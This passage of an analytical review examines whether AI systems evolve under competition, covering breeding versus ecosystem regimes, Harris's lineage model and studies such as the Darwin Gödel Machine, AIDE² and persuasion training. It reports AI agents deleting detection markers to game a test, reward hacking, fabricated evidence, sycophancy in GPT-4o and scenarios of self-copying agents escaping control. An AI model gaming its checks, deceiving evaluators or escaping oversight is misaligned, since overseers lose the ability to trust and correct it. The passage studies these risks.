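Hendrycks anticipated the appeal to breeding in an appendix to his paper, where he writes that selecting an AI system because it is more competitive is easily interpreted as natural selection. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection. He cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that the difference between artificial and natural selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Boudry and Friederich agree, since Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, but they think the difference is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve.

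Suppose a firm has to choose between two models. The safe one would bring in $10 million a year. The more profitable one would bring in $11 million, partly by misleading customers, who would lose $3 million as a result. The firm's costs are $8 million with either model, and its managers would prefer the safe one.

At these prices the managers have a real choice. The firm would make $2 million with the safe model instead of $3 million, which shareholders may dislike but the firm can survive. Suppose rivals then adopt the profitable model and cut their prices, so that the firm would bring in $2.5 million less with either model. It would lose $500,000 a year with the safe model and still earn $500,000 with the profitable one. The managers still sign the contract, but any firm that keeps choosing the safe model will eventually close. Hendrycks's description fits this case well, because the managers'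 values no longer affect which model spreads.

But we can't tell from his description which model competition will favour. If courts made firms repay half of what customers lose, the profitable model would bring in $1.5 million less and fall behind the safe one. Even ruthless managers would then choose the safe model. People can approve every decision without steering the process, as Hendrycks says, but competition doesn't have to reward selfishness.

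Hendrycks adds that selection by people can come too late. A dog breeder can wait for the next litter, but removing AI agents that a society depends on may be as impractical as shutting down the internet to rebuild it with better security.

### Testing only outward behaviour

Boudry condensed his objections to the April paper into a commentary for PNAS. The journal published it with an answer from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), *Reply to Boudry*, dated 2 July. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be very dangerous, but they disagree about how well breeding works and how long it will last.

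Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even while people control it, because tests of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, as opposed to its genes. A phenotypic test of an AI system measures its behavior rather than its internal processes, and can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Testing can miss a rare failure that will happen many times in use. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each task, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent tests is $1-(1-p)^n$. Suppose it fails catastrophically once in a million tasks. A developer who runs 100,000 tests has about a 10% chance of seeing a catastrophic failure. If customers then use the system for 100 million tasks, they can expect about 100 of them. A 95% chance of seeing one in testing would take about three million tests, and even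 that assumes the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that developers will probably have to judge AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that this carries some risk. But breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. He and Friederich had already conceded that breeding sometimes went badly, as when some new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. A trait that disappears during testing is a harder problem than poison in a potato, which is present whether or not the potato is being tested.

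Selection can produce such traits without intelligence or intent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes an example from Avida, a system similar to Tierra in which the organisms are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Some mutations change how quickly an organism copies itself, and some let it perform small logical calculations on numbers from its environment (*Origin of life in a digital microcosm*, 2017). In the experiment, performing those calculations gave an organism extra processing speed, so it could copy itself sooner.

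Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, so he needed to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they seemed dead in the test. In the main population, they copied themselves faster than their parents had.

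Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could benefit from the calculations afterwards. He solved the problem by monitoring the main population and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

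Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often tests fail like this. But the example does counter Boudry and Friederich's objection that an AI system would hide its selfishness from developers only if it was already selfish, which would make deception a circular explanation of where selfishness comes from. Ofria's organisms had no motives to hide. They came to deceive the test because mutations that happened to suppress copying during it let their carriers survive. Boudry and Friederich also doubted that deception could build up over many generations without developers taking countermeasures. Ofria did take countermeasures, and the organisms evolved to evade the first one.

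The outcome in this example depended on two opposing pressures, because the main environment rewarded fast copying while the test punished it. If test scores alone had determined which organisms reproduced, failing to meet Ofria's standard would have brought no hidden reward. AI developers face the same problem when customers reward behaviour that safety tests penalise, such as an agent cutting corners to finish sooner. They have less reason to worry about traits that nobody rewards.

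### Whether deception serves an AI system's interests

Müller and colleagues argue that AI systems that deceive people could gain leverage over them and use it to acquire more abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Their argument applies whether the deception evolved or emerged from training.

Boudry thinks this misuses the word "deception". A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know it is fooling birds, but its genes benefit because moths that fool birds leave more offspring. He sees no such benefit for a language model (an AI system trained to predict text). It learned to produce deceptive passages from human writing, just as it learned to produce love letters, and in his view whether anyone believes the deceptive passages doesn't affect how widely the model spreads.

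He cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who reached similar conclusions in *The Resource Frame*, an essay on the AI Prospects newsletter that he revised in January 2026. Drexler thinks people picture AI as a creature because every intelligence they have met is a product of evolution. In animals, selection acts on whole organisms, and one that fails to survive and reproduce passes nothing on. Machine learning selects numerical settings, designs and training methods by how well they perform a task, and a system's own survival is not part of the goal. Many products contain no lasting individual that could survive, because they use dozens of models only briefly.

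Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, since people select both to be useful and pleasing. He worries that AI systems will become so good at pleasing people that they damage human judgment and values. He also expects language models to imitate the ambition and self-preservation in their training data. But he thinks these habits are easier to change than an animal's drives, because an animal's whole body and mind evolved around survival.

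This is a good reason not to assume that AI systems want to survive, but deception can still affect how widely they spread. If a model misleads users into thinking its work is better than it is, they will recommend it, and its developer will probably reuse the training recipe. The recipe is then copied as the moth's genes are, without the model or the recipe needing to want anything. The strength of this effect depends on how often people discover the deception and what they do about it. Boudry points out that laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively, which makes the deception they can detect less likely to spread.

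Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is uneven. Those who think capable AI must be dangerous need to show that it always will be, while he can show that safe AI is possible by finding one workable design that stays under control. His argument doesn't show that competing firms would choose that design, and the firm with two models might not.

### How near the ecosystem regime is

Müller and colleagues say that current AI systems have copied themselves without authorisation in experiments. They accept that evolution didn't produce this ability, but think the ability makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

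In the April paper they also pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves AI agents for writing software. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. They see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because an agent's chance of having descendants depends mostly on its scores on two sets of coding problems that people chose. His argument is better, because people are still the breeders as long as they set the test and can stop the program, even if the program automates the work.

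AI systems that can copy themselves would form an evolving population only if the copies differed in ways that later copies inherited, and if enough copies escaped removal for many generations.

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", a reference to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had spent hundreds of millions of years evolving in the wild, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues agreed about the virus but replied that they had meant that scientists already knew the possible routes to a new pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have limited them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and notes that many epidemiologists had expected influenza.

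His point about evolutionary history is less reassuring than it looks, because a virus had to evolve every ability it uses to spread, while an AI system could start with abilities it gained from training on human knowledge, such as writing software and persuading people. It might therefore need far less time in the wild to become a serious problem.

Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that these systems would be hard to eradicate, because imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, because computer viruses have never permanently overcome the defences against them and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He also expects docile AI systems to help hunt the feral ones.

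The comparison with parasites depends on what feral AI systems would need. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them. AI systems that needed only computers and electricity might not need people to survive, which would make them more like a competing species. Boudry acknowledges in a footnote that early humans drove several large animals to extinction, but argues that feral AI systems, unlike those humans, would face rivals of similar ability. That argument is reasonable as long as the domesticated systems stay loyal and people give them enough resources.

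### Precaution

Because experts disagree about the danger, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues conclude that regulators should act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible, including the collapse of society.

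Boudry answers that banning a technology also does harm. He blames excessive precaution for the slow growth of nuclear power, and so for deaths from the pollution of the fossil fuels burned instead. He also thinks people died because several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, since COVID-19 caused more clots than the vaccine did. But following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, he accepts special caution when harm would be both catastrophic and irreversible.

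Müller and colleagues' conclusion goes further than the Rio Declaration, whose reference to cost-effective measures already requires some weighing of costs. Boudry and Müller and colleagues disagree less in practice than their dispute over principles suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, which would sacrifice few benefits. Müller and colleagues also want complete central control over AI reproduction, which would sacrifice far more, and the case for it depends more heavily on how likely the worst outcomes are.

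### Between the two regimes

Many AI systems have features of both regimes. Anyone can copy and modify open-weight models such as those on Hugging Face. People still choose which models to copy, as breeders do, but the original developer cannot control their choices or recall the copies.

| Case | What makes the copies | What determines which spread | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed commercial model | Its developer | The developer's tests, then customers | The developer |
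| Darwin Gödel Machine | An automated program | Coding tests that researchers chose | The researchers |
| Open-weight model | Anyone with the weights | The separate aims of many users | Nobody, once copies are widespread |
| Programs in Tierra | The programs themselves | Success in getting memory and processing time | Whoever runs the host computer |
| Feral AI agent | The agent itself | Success in finding computers and avoiding removal | Only someone who could find every copy |

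Müller and colleagues wrote in April that this open copying "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original developer selects for docility, platforms may later select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry calls it breeding with many breeders, which is how most crops and dogs developed. Medieval farmers had no central plan, and dog owners with different purposes produced many kinds of dog. He infers that AI systems are less likely to all become selfish if their users are varied.

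That inference holds only where users want different things. If nearly all of them enjoy flattery, their thousands of independent choices will favor models that flatter. Variety also doesn't protect against a single dangerous lineage. If 9,999 people adapt a model responsibly and one person turns it into an agent that copies itself, the average model will still be docile, but only the dangerous one will spread without anyone's help.

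*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how animals and plants go feral, notes that some domesticated populations have established themselves in nature, even though domestication tends to make organisms less able to thrive there. AI agents may be better equipped to survive on their own than most farm animals, because an agent that manages computers and payments for a client already does much of what it would need to do to keep running without one.

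A company could also leave the breeder regime gradually. It might approve every new agent at first, then let agents launch helpers for routine jobs, and later let them keep and modify the helpers that did best. People would have authorised each step, but eventually nobody would be choosing which agents multiplied. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeding and ecosystems without measurable thresholds, and that they should assess the whole system around a model as well as the model. For this company, a regulator could measure what share of new agents a person had approved, how much each agent inherited from the last, and how long it would take to shut down an entire lineage.

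## When AI systems design their successors

An agent that modifies its own helpers does part of a developer's job. People may still decide which helpers get computing time, so this can remain a breeder regime, but they now choose among variants that the AI system itself produced.

The usual mathematics of evolution doesn't suit AI systems that design their successors. Because DNA mutations are small and roughly reversible, a population tends to settle around types that do well and whose mutants also do well. A very fit type whose mutants mostly do badly can lose to a less fit one. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments on viruses have confirmed it. A chain of AI redesigns, by contrast, is very unlikely to lead back to its starting point. Harris therefore built a model in which evolution only moves forward, along the branches of an infinite tree.

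### Programs on a branching tree

Each point on Harris's tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design. The program's own code determines how likely each successor is. People can't change those probabilities, but they decide each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power its descendants receive.

A lineage in this model is one program and all its descendants. Its size grows or shrinks each generation in proportion to the average fitness of its current members. Suppose one program has a fitness of 1.5, but all its later descendants have a fitness of 0.9. A rival and all its descendants have a steady 1.1. If both lineages start at size 1, they develop like this:

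| Generations later | Fast starter's lineage | Steady lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 2.59 |

The steady lineage is larger from the third generation on, even though its founder was less fit. Harris captures this with the lineage exponent, which is the average factor by which a lineage grows per generation in the long run:

$$g = \lim_{s\to\infty}\left(\bar f_0\,\bar f_1\cdots\bar f_{s-1}\right)^{1/s}$$

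Here $\bar f_t$ is the average fitness of the lineage's members after $t$ generations. The formula multiplies these averages because growth compounds. The fast starter's single good generation makes no difference in the long run, so its exponent is 0.9, while its rival's is 1.1.

If one of two competing lineages has a higher exponent, it eventually makes up nearly all of their combined population. A lineage can also crowd out another with the same exponent. For example, a lineage with a constant fitness of 1 will crowd out one whose fitness runs 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, although both have an exponent of 1.

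A developer can measure how well a program does now, but its exponent depends on successors that don't exist yet. Choosing the best current system can therefore mean choosing a lineage with poor prospects.

### When fitness rises

Fisher's theorem guarantees that average fitness never falls if descendants are exact copies of their parents. This no longer holds once programs redesign themselves. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness can fall to zero, and selection can't prevent this because there are no other successors to select.

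Harris restores the guarantee with a condition he calls locking. A locked copy of a program has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. Locking holds if every program has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of producing a locked copy of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any branch of the tree can reach or approach.

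To see why, suppose the limit on fitness is 2 and a tenth of every program's successors are locked copies. Programs still redesigning themselves lose that tenth each generation, so their numbers grow by a factor of at most 1.8. A locked line with a fitness of 1.9 will outgrow them. If redesign later produces a program with a fitness of 1.95, its locked copies will outgrow the 1.9 line.

Locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so the guarantee comes from systems that no longer redesign themselves. Developers do something similar when they keep an old model's weights in case its replacement disappoints. But Harris's theorem requires the locked copies to keep running and competing for computing resources, so storing the weights is not enough.

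A weaker condition is that every program has at least a fixed chance of designing a successor as fit as itself. This sets a minimum for long-run growth, but average fitness may go up and down forever. The upper limit on fitness also matters, because without it a new program could be so fit that its successors outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even if most of those successors are useless. Average fitness would then soar even though most programs were failures.

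High fitness is good for people only if computing goes to the systems that benefit them. Even then, high average fitness may not be enough. Nearly all programs could be close to the maximum, but people would still be at risk if one bad program could cause a catastrophe.

### Capability, deception and objective tests

Harris then supposes that a program gains computing power in two ways, by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate it. He assumes that the two contributions add together and evolve independently. With locking and a limit on fitness, both rise to their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 1.2 and deception up to 0.3, a fully capable, honest population grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. An equally capable variant that deceives as well as possible has a fitness of 1.5, so it will take over.

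This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, since any trait that raises fitness without a drawback will spread. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough and cut off their computing, deception would lower fitness and honesty would spread instead. In Harris's model, people allocate computing according to what they believe about each system, so deceiving them can help a system spread, and Boudry's objection that it doesn't help a language model spread does not hold there.

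Harris tentatively proposes allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgment. A program would then gain nothing by charming its evaluators. He accepts that programs might still exploit flaws in the test (reward hacking), but argues that this would not specifically favour programs that deceive people.

An AI system can do well on a measurable task without benefiting people. Suppose coding agents receive computing power according to how many automated tests their software passes. An agent that passes 61% but leaves security holes that no test covers will outgrow a careful agent that passes 60%. Customers are worse off, even though neither agent has deceived anyone. The remedy works best where a test can capture nearly everything people want, as in multiplying large numbers quickly, and would work badly for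 advice about a divorce. People also still have to use their judgment to choose the task.

Automated tests can even favour something close to deception. Ofria automatically tested how fast his digital organisms copied themselves, and they evolved to seem dead during the test. An AI system that behaves well only when tested also misleads anyone who relies on the results.

The programs in Harris's model don't communicate, form coalitions or change their designs in response to what people and other programs do. Each program has a single parent, so two lineages can never combine their improvements. But in at least one working system, described in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), coding agents modify themselves using evidence from different lineages, including the records of several agents that attempted the same task. An improvement can then spread without the lineage that produced it growing.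 Harris's theorems also describe what happens after unlimited time, without showing how many generations it would take to get close to that outcome.

### Three modes of evolution

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, studied speed directly. In each generation of their model, everyone chooses between two actions, and only those who choose the one that works have offspring. A lineage whose members all choose the likelier action will die out the first time that action fails. In the long run, a lineage does best if its members split in proportion to the odds, so if an action works 60% of the time, 60% of them should choose it.

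Growth regret is the growth that a population loses by splitting in any other way. If an action works with probability $p$ and a share $b$ of the population chooses it, the regret is

$$R = p\,\ln\frac{p}{b} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-b}$$

The regret is the shortfall in expected logarithmic growth per generation, and it is zero only when $b = p$. If 40% of a population chooses an action that works 60% of the time, the regret is 0.081, so the population grows about 8% less per generation than it could.

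Lo and Zhao start with a population suited to odds of 40% and then change the odds to 60%. Only one member in 10,000 already suits the new odds. They compare how long three modes of evolution take to eliminate 99% of the regret:

| Mode | How the population adapts | Average generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Inherited behaviour stays fixed, and the better-adapted lineage outgrows the other | 145 |
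| Lamarckian | Members also learn, and pass on what they have learned | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Members also create variants of their own behaviour, keep the best and learn from there | 6.2 with one variant, 3.9 with ten |

In these simulations, learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, and a variant closes a random fraction of it, up to half. Regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so closing 90% of the gap eliminates about 99% of the regret. Darwinian evolution is slow mainly because the adapted lineage starts out rare. The model has no mutation, so the Darwinian population would never adapt if no member started with the right behaviour.

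Evolution can be slower when learning is inherited. If learning closes only 1% of the gap each generation, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, longer than Darwinian evolution.

In agent-directed evolution, the agent also decides how many variants to create. If its only goal is speed, it should create as many as it can. Lo and Zhao compare this to OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents reached their proposed solution in about 88 hours. An agent whose goal is to keep costs down should stop when another variant would cost more than it saves.

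These numbers favour agent-directed evolution because Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves in the right direction and that an external evaluator always picks the best one. They then consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent's measured performance keeps improving, but its behaviour converges on that target, and creating more variants gets it there sooner.

Natural selection can still correct the population, because a lineage that kept the right behaviour will grow faster, but this can take a very long time. If the evaluator aims for a 50% split when 60% is best, the correct lineage gains only about 2% per generation on its rival, by Lo and Zhao's formula. It would need roughly 450 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. A smaller error would take even longer to correct.

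AI systems may not get even this slow correction, because it works only if real results determine which lineage grows. A developer may instead give computing power to whichever system the flawed evaluator scores highest. Real results can also mean commercial success, which is not the same as benefiting people.

### A system that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues saw as a step towards an ecosystem, puts some of these ideas into practice. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI system that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

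The experiment began with one coding agent, made up of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the program chose a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A language model usually read the record of a task the parent had failed and proposed an improvement. The parent then rewrote its own code. Only the code around the agents' language model evolved.

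The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had learned to edit files more precisely, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. These changes also helped when the agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

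Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so building only on the top scorer could have missed it. This supports Harris's view that current fitness is a poor guide to a lineage's prospects. The later Huxley–Gödel Machine applies the same idea. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides evolution with a measure based on clades, biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

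It is less clear that the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes were designed in any useful sense. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) analysed 145 rewrites from the public records, each prompted by one of the parent agent's failures. If seeing that failure helped the agent fix its cause, the rewrites should have fixed it more often than the parent's other failures. Only 12 rewrites fixed the failure that prompted them, compared with about 16 expected by chance. A typical rewrite on SWE-bench fixed about seven tasks and broke about six.

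Selection could still have produced the rising scores. Rong He simulated the SWE-bench run with rewrites that brought no improvement on average, and the best agent typically reached 51%, almost exactly the real result. When the actual program always rewrote its latest agent instead of choosing from the archive, the best score in 80 rounds was 23.3%. In Price equation terms, most of the improvement could have come from selection and very little from transmission, as with random mutation.

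One clear advantage of self-editing was that it produced more working agents to select from. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing.

A better model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, might make better-targeted changes, but fixing the intended problem doesn't guarantee a fitter successor. In one of Rong He's experiments, a small language model revised its written instructions after seeing a question it had got wrong. The revision corrected that answer 52% of the time, compared with 27% for its other wrong answers. But the model's overall score fell by an average of 19 points, often because it had rewritten a line that kept its answers short and in the right format.

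### Gaming the tests

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to address a fault in Claude, which sometimes made up results for tools it had never run. Their software added special markers to the record whenever an agent actually ran a tool. If those markers appeared in Claude's ordinary text, Claude was imitating a tool instead of using it.

One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two rewrites by removing the markers that the test used to detect the fault, despite instructions to leave them alone. The best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the code that checked for the fault, and found that cheating was more common when agents could see it. The cheating agent's win is a problem for Harris's remedy, because the scoring was automatic. The researchers could identify the cheating because they had a record of every change to the code.

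A newer system had better results with hidden tests. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites an agent that does AI research. The agent sees one set of scores while it works, but AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it improves the agent's results on data the agent never sees. In eight days AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749.

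The researchers then measured how often reward hacking occurred in writing fast code for graphics chips, a type of task not used in selection. The rate fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for this. In one task, AIDE² found that a single failed test case crashed the scoring script, and it repaired the script instead of exploiting the fault. Hidden tests seem to help, but the final agent still gamed its visible score in about a third of cases. The hidden tests measured performance at research tasks, not whether the results were good for people.

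An agent's score can also rise while it loses the ability to do some tasks. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen evolved agents and found that every one could do some tasks it previously couldn't, but could no longer do others. Most gains in reliability also made the agents more expensive to run.

In AIDE²'s main run, the human-designed agent did all the rewriting, so the agents were not designing their own successors as they do in Harris's model. When one of the evolved agents did the rewriting instead, its runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-designed agent. With only three runs each, Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which was better at making improvements.

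Both systems changed only the code around a language model, not the model itself. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents could improve the algorithms that train models. On its scale, the existing algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result is 1.0. The average score was 0.166, and the best system reached 0.250. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 did not change how the model learns. Agents changed this much more often at higher reasoning effort, in up to 64% of submissions, compared with 8% at the lowest effort.

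## What competition for users and among agents does to AI behaviour

Commercial AI systems compete for customers, votes and attention, whereas the self-rewriting agents competed for scores on researchers' tests. Many commercial systems also work alongside other agents. Researchers have begun to measure how these conditions affect the systems' behaviour, and often describe the results as evolution.

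A population of AI systems can become less honest in several ways. Buyers may select for dishonesty by keeping the dishonest systems and dropping the rest. A developer may train a system on a poor measure, such as sales, that dishonesty happens to improve. An agent may also imitate another agent's dishonesty. The distinction matters because a developer can change its own training measure, but has much less control over what buyers reward or how other companies' agents behave.

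### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. Each model wrote two competing messages based on a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between the messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's reasons. Each trained model then competed against its original version on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

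These are the results when training included the audience's reasons:

| Task | Model | Wins against its original self | Problem checked for | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
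| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also became more common in both models. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, so any increase in falsehoods is a bad sign, but most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The abstract gives relative figures, which make them look larger. For example, it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from different training methods, and the 14% amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

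The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But falsehoods can't explain most of that model's success. Only 2.6% of its pitches misrepresented the product, and even if all of those had won, they would have accounted for only 1.3 points of its 5.9-point lead over the original model in the simulation. Livelier writing may explain the rest.

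El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by averages of 18% and 19% in relative terms. Disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

These results come from training on a poor measure. The messages competed with each other, but the models did not spread or die out, so in the Price equation the change in each model counts as transmission rather than selection. The experiment shows what a firm may get if it trains a model on sales alone, but not whether that firm would then take customers from more honest firms.

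A later experiment found a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in criminal cases from the records of London's Old Bailey. Each prosecutor had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify any evidence it made up.

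The researchers trained the prosecutors by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward, and based the reward almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards conviction. Before training, the two main models moved a sceptical juror by 49 and 37 percentage points. After 100 training steps, both moved the juror by 86 points. Their made-up claims also rose from about one per case to more than six, and became more frequent when the models sold houses or gave nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

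Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward didn't depend on whether the persuasion was honest. As training went on, the models also got worse at telling made-up claims from real evidence, so some of their false claims weren't deliberate lies.

The researchers then tried to correct the behaviour. Listing the forbidden tactics in the instructions helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Models trained to spot fabrications became almost perfect at spotting them but barely more honest. Deducting reward for each forbidden tactic worked better, cutting their number by more than half, but persuasiveness then improved by only about a quarter. Starting from examples of clean argument by a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, helped on both counts, with forbidden tactics falling by 60% to 72% and persuasiveness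 rising by 31% to 49%. So developers can train away much of this behaviour if they can detect it, but they give up some persuasiveness.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make models less honest. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a 50-step run produced no statistically clear change in honesty, and fine-tuning for honesty made a model lie less often.

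Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evolving Deception* that deception wins when agents evolve, based on a simulated bidding contest. Two agents with private strengths and weaknesses bid for a client's contract, and afterwards an agent could reflect on the session and revise its own instructions. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after a revision, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%.

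But GPT-5 was already telling at least one falsehood in 94% of sessions when it was winning 6% of them, so it wasn't losing because it was unwilling to deceive. When the researchers steered some agents towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, but they still counted more than five deceptive claims per session from it, so it is hard to conclude much about how a truthful bidder would have done. Each agent revised its instructions only once, and no agent multiplied or disappeared, so the agents were learning from a poor measure rather than undergoing selection, despite the paper's title.

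### User approval and GPT-4o

Real users had a similar effect on ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user approval contributed to the mistake at two stages.

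During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the launch, it ran A/B tests, which compare how users respond to different versions, and the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response.

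OpenAI trained the new version on a reward that was a poor measure, then selected it over the old version and launched it to everyone because users seemed to prefer it. This selection happened in a breeder regime, and the company reversed its choice within days, after watching how the update behaved in use. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems like this even when the A/B tests look good. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

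Even without the update, GPT-4o had an agreeable style that some users grew attached to. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, paying customers protested so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

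On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Campaigners called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). OpenAI went ahead, pointing out that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That share was bound to be small because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own software, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

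Users' attachment to GPT-4o kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months. Shortly before its removal, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to build their own versions of it. If those versions reproduced its style, they would count as its descendants under the wider definition, even without its weights.

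### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each of which had one faulty test that correct code failed. They could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to get past the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

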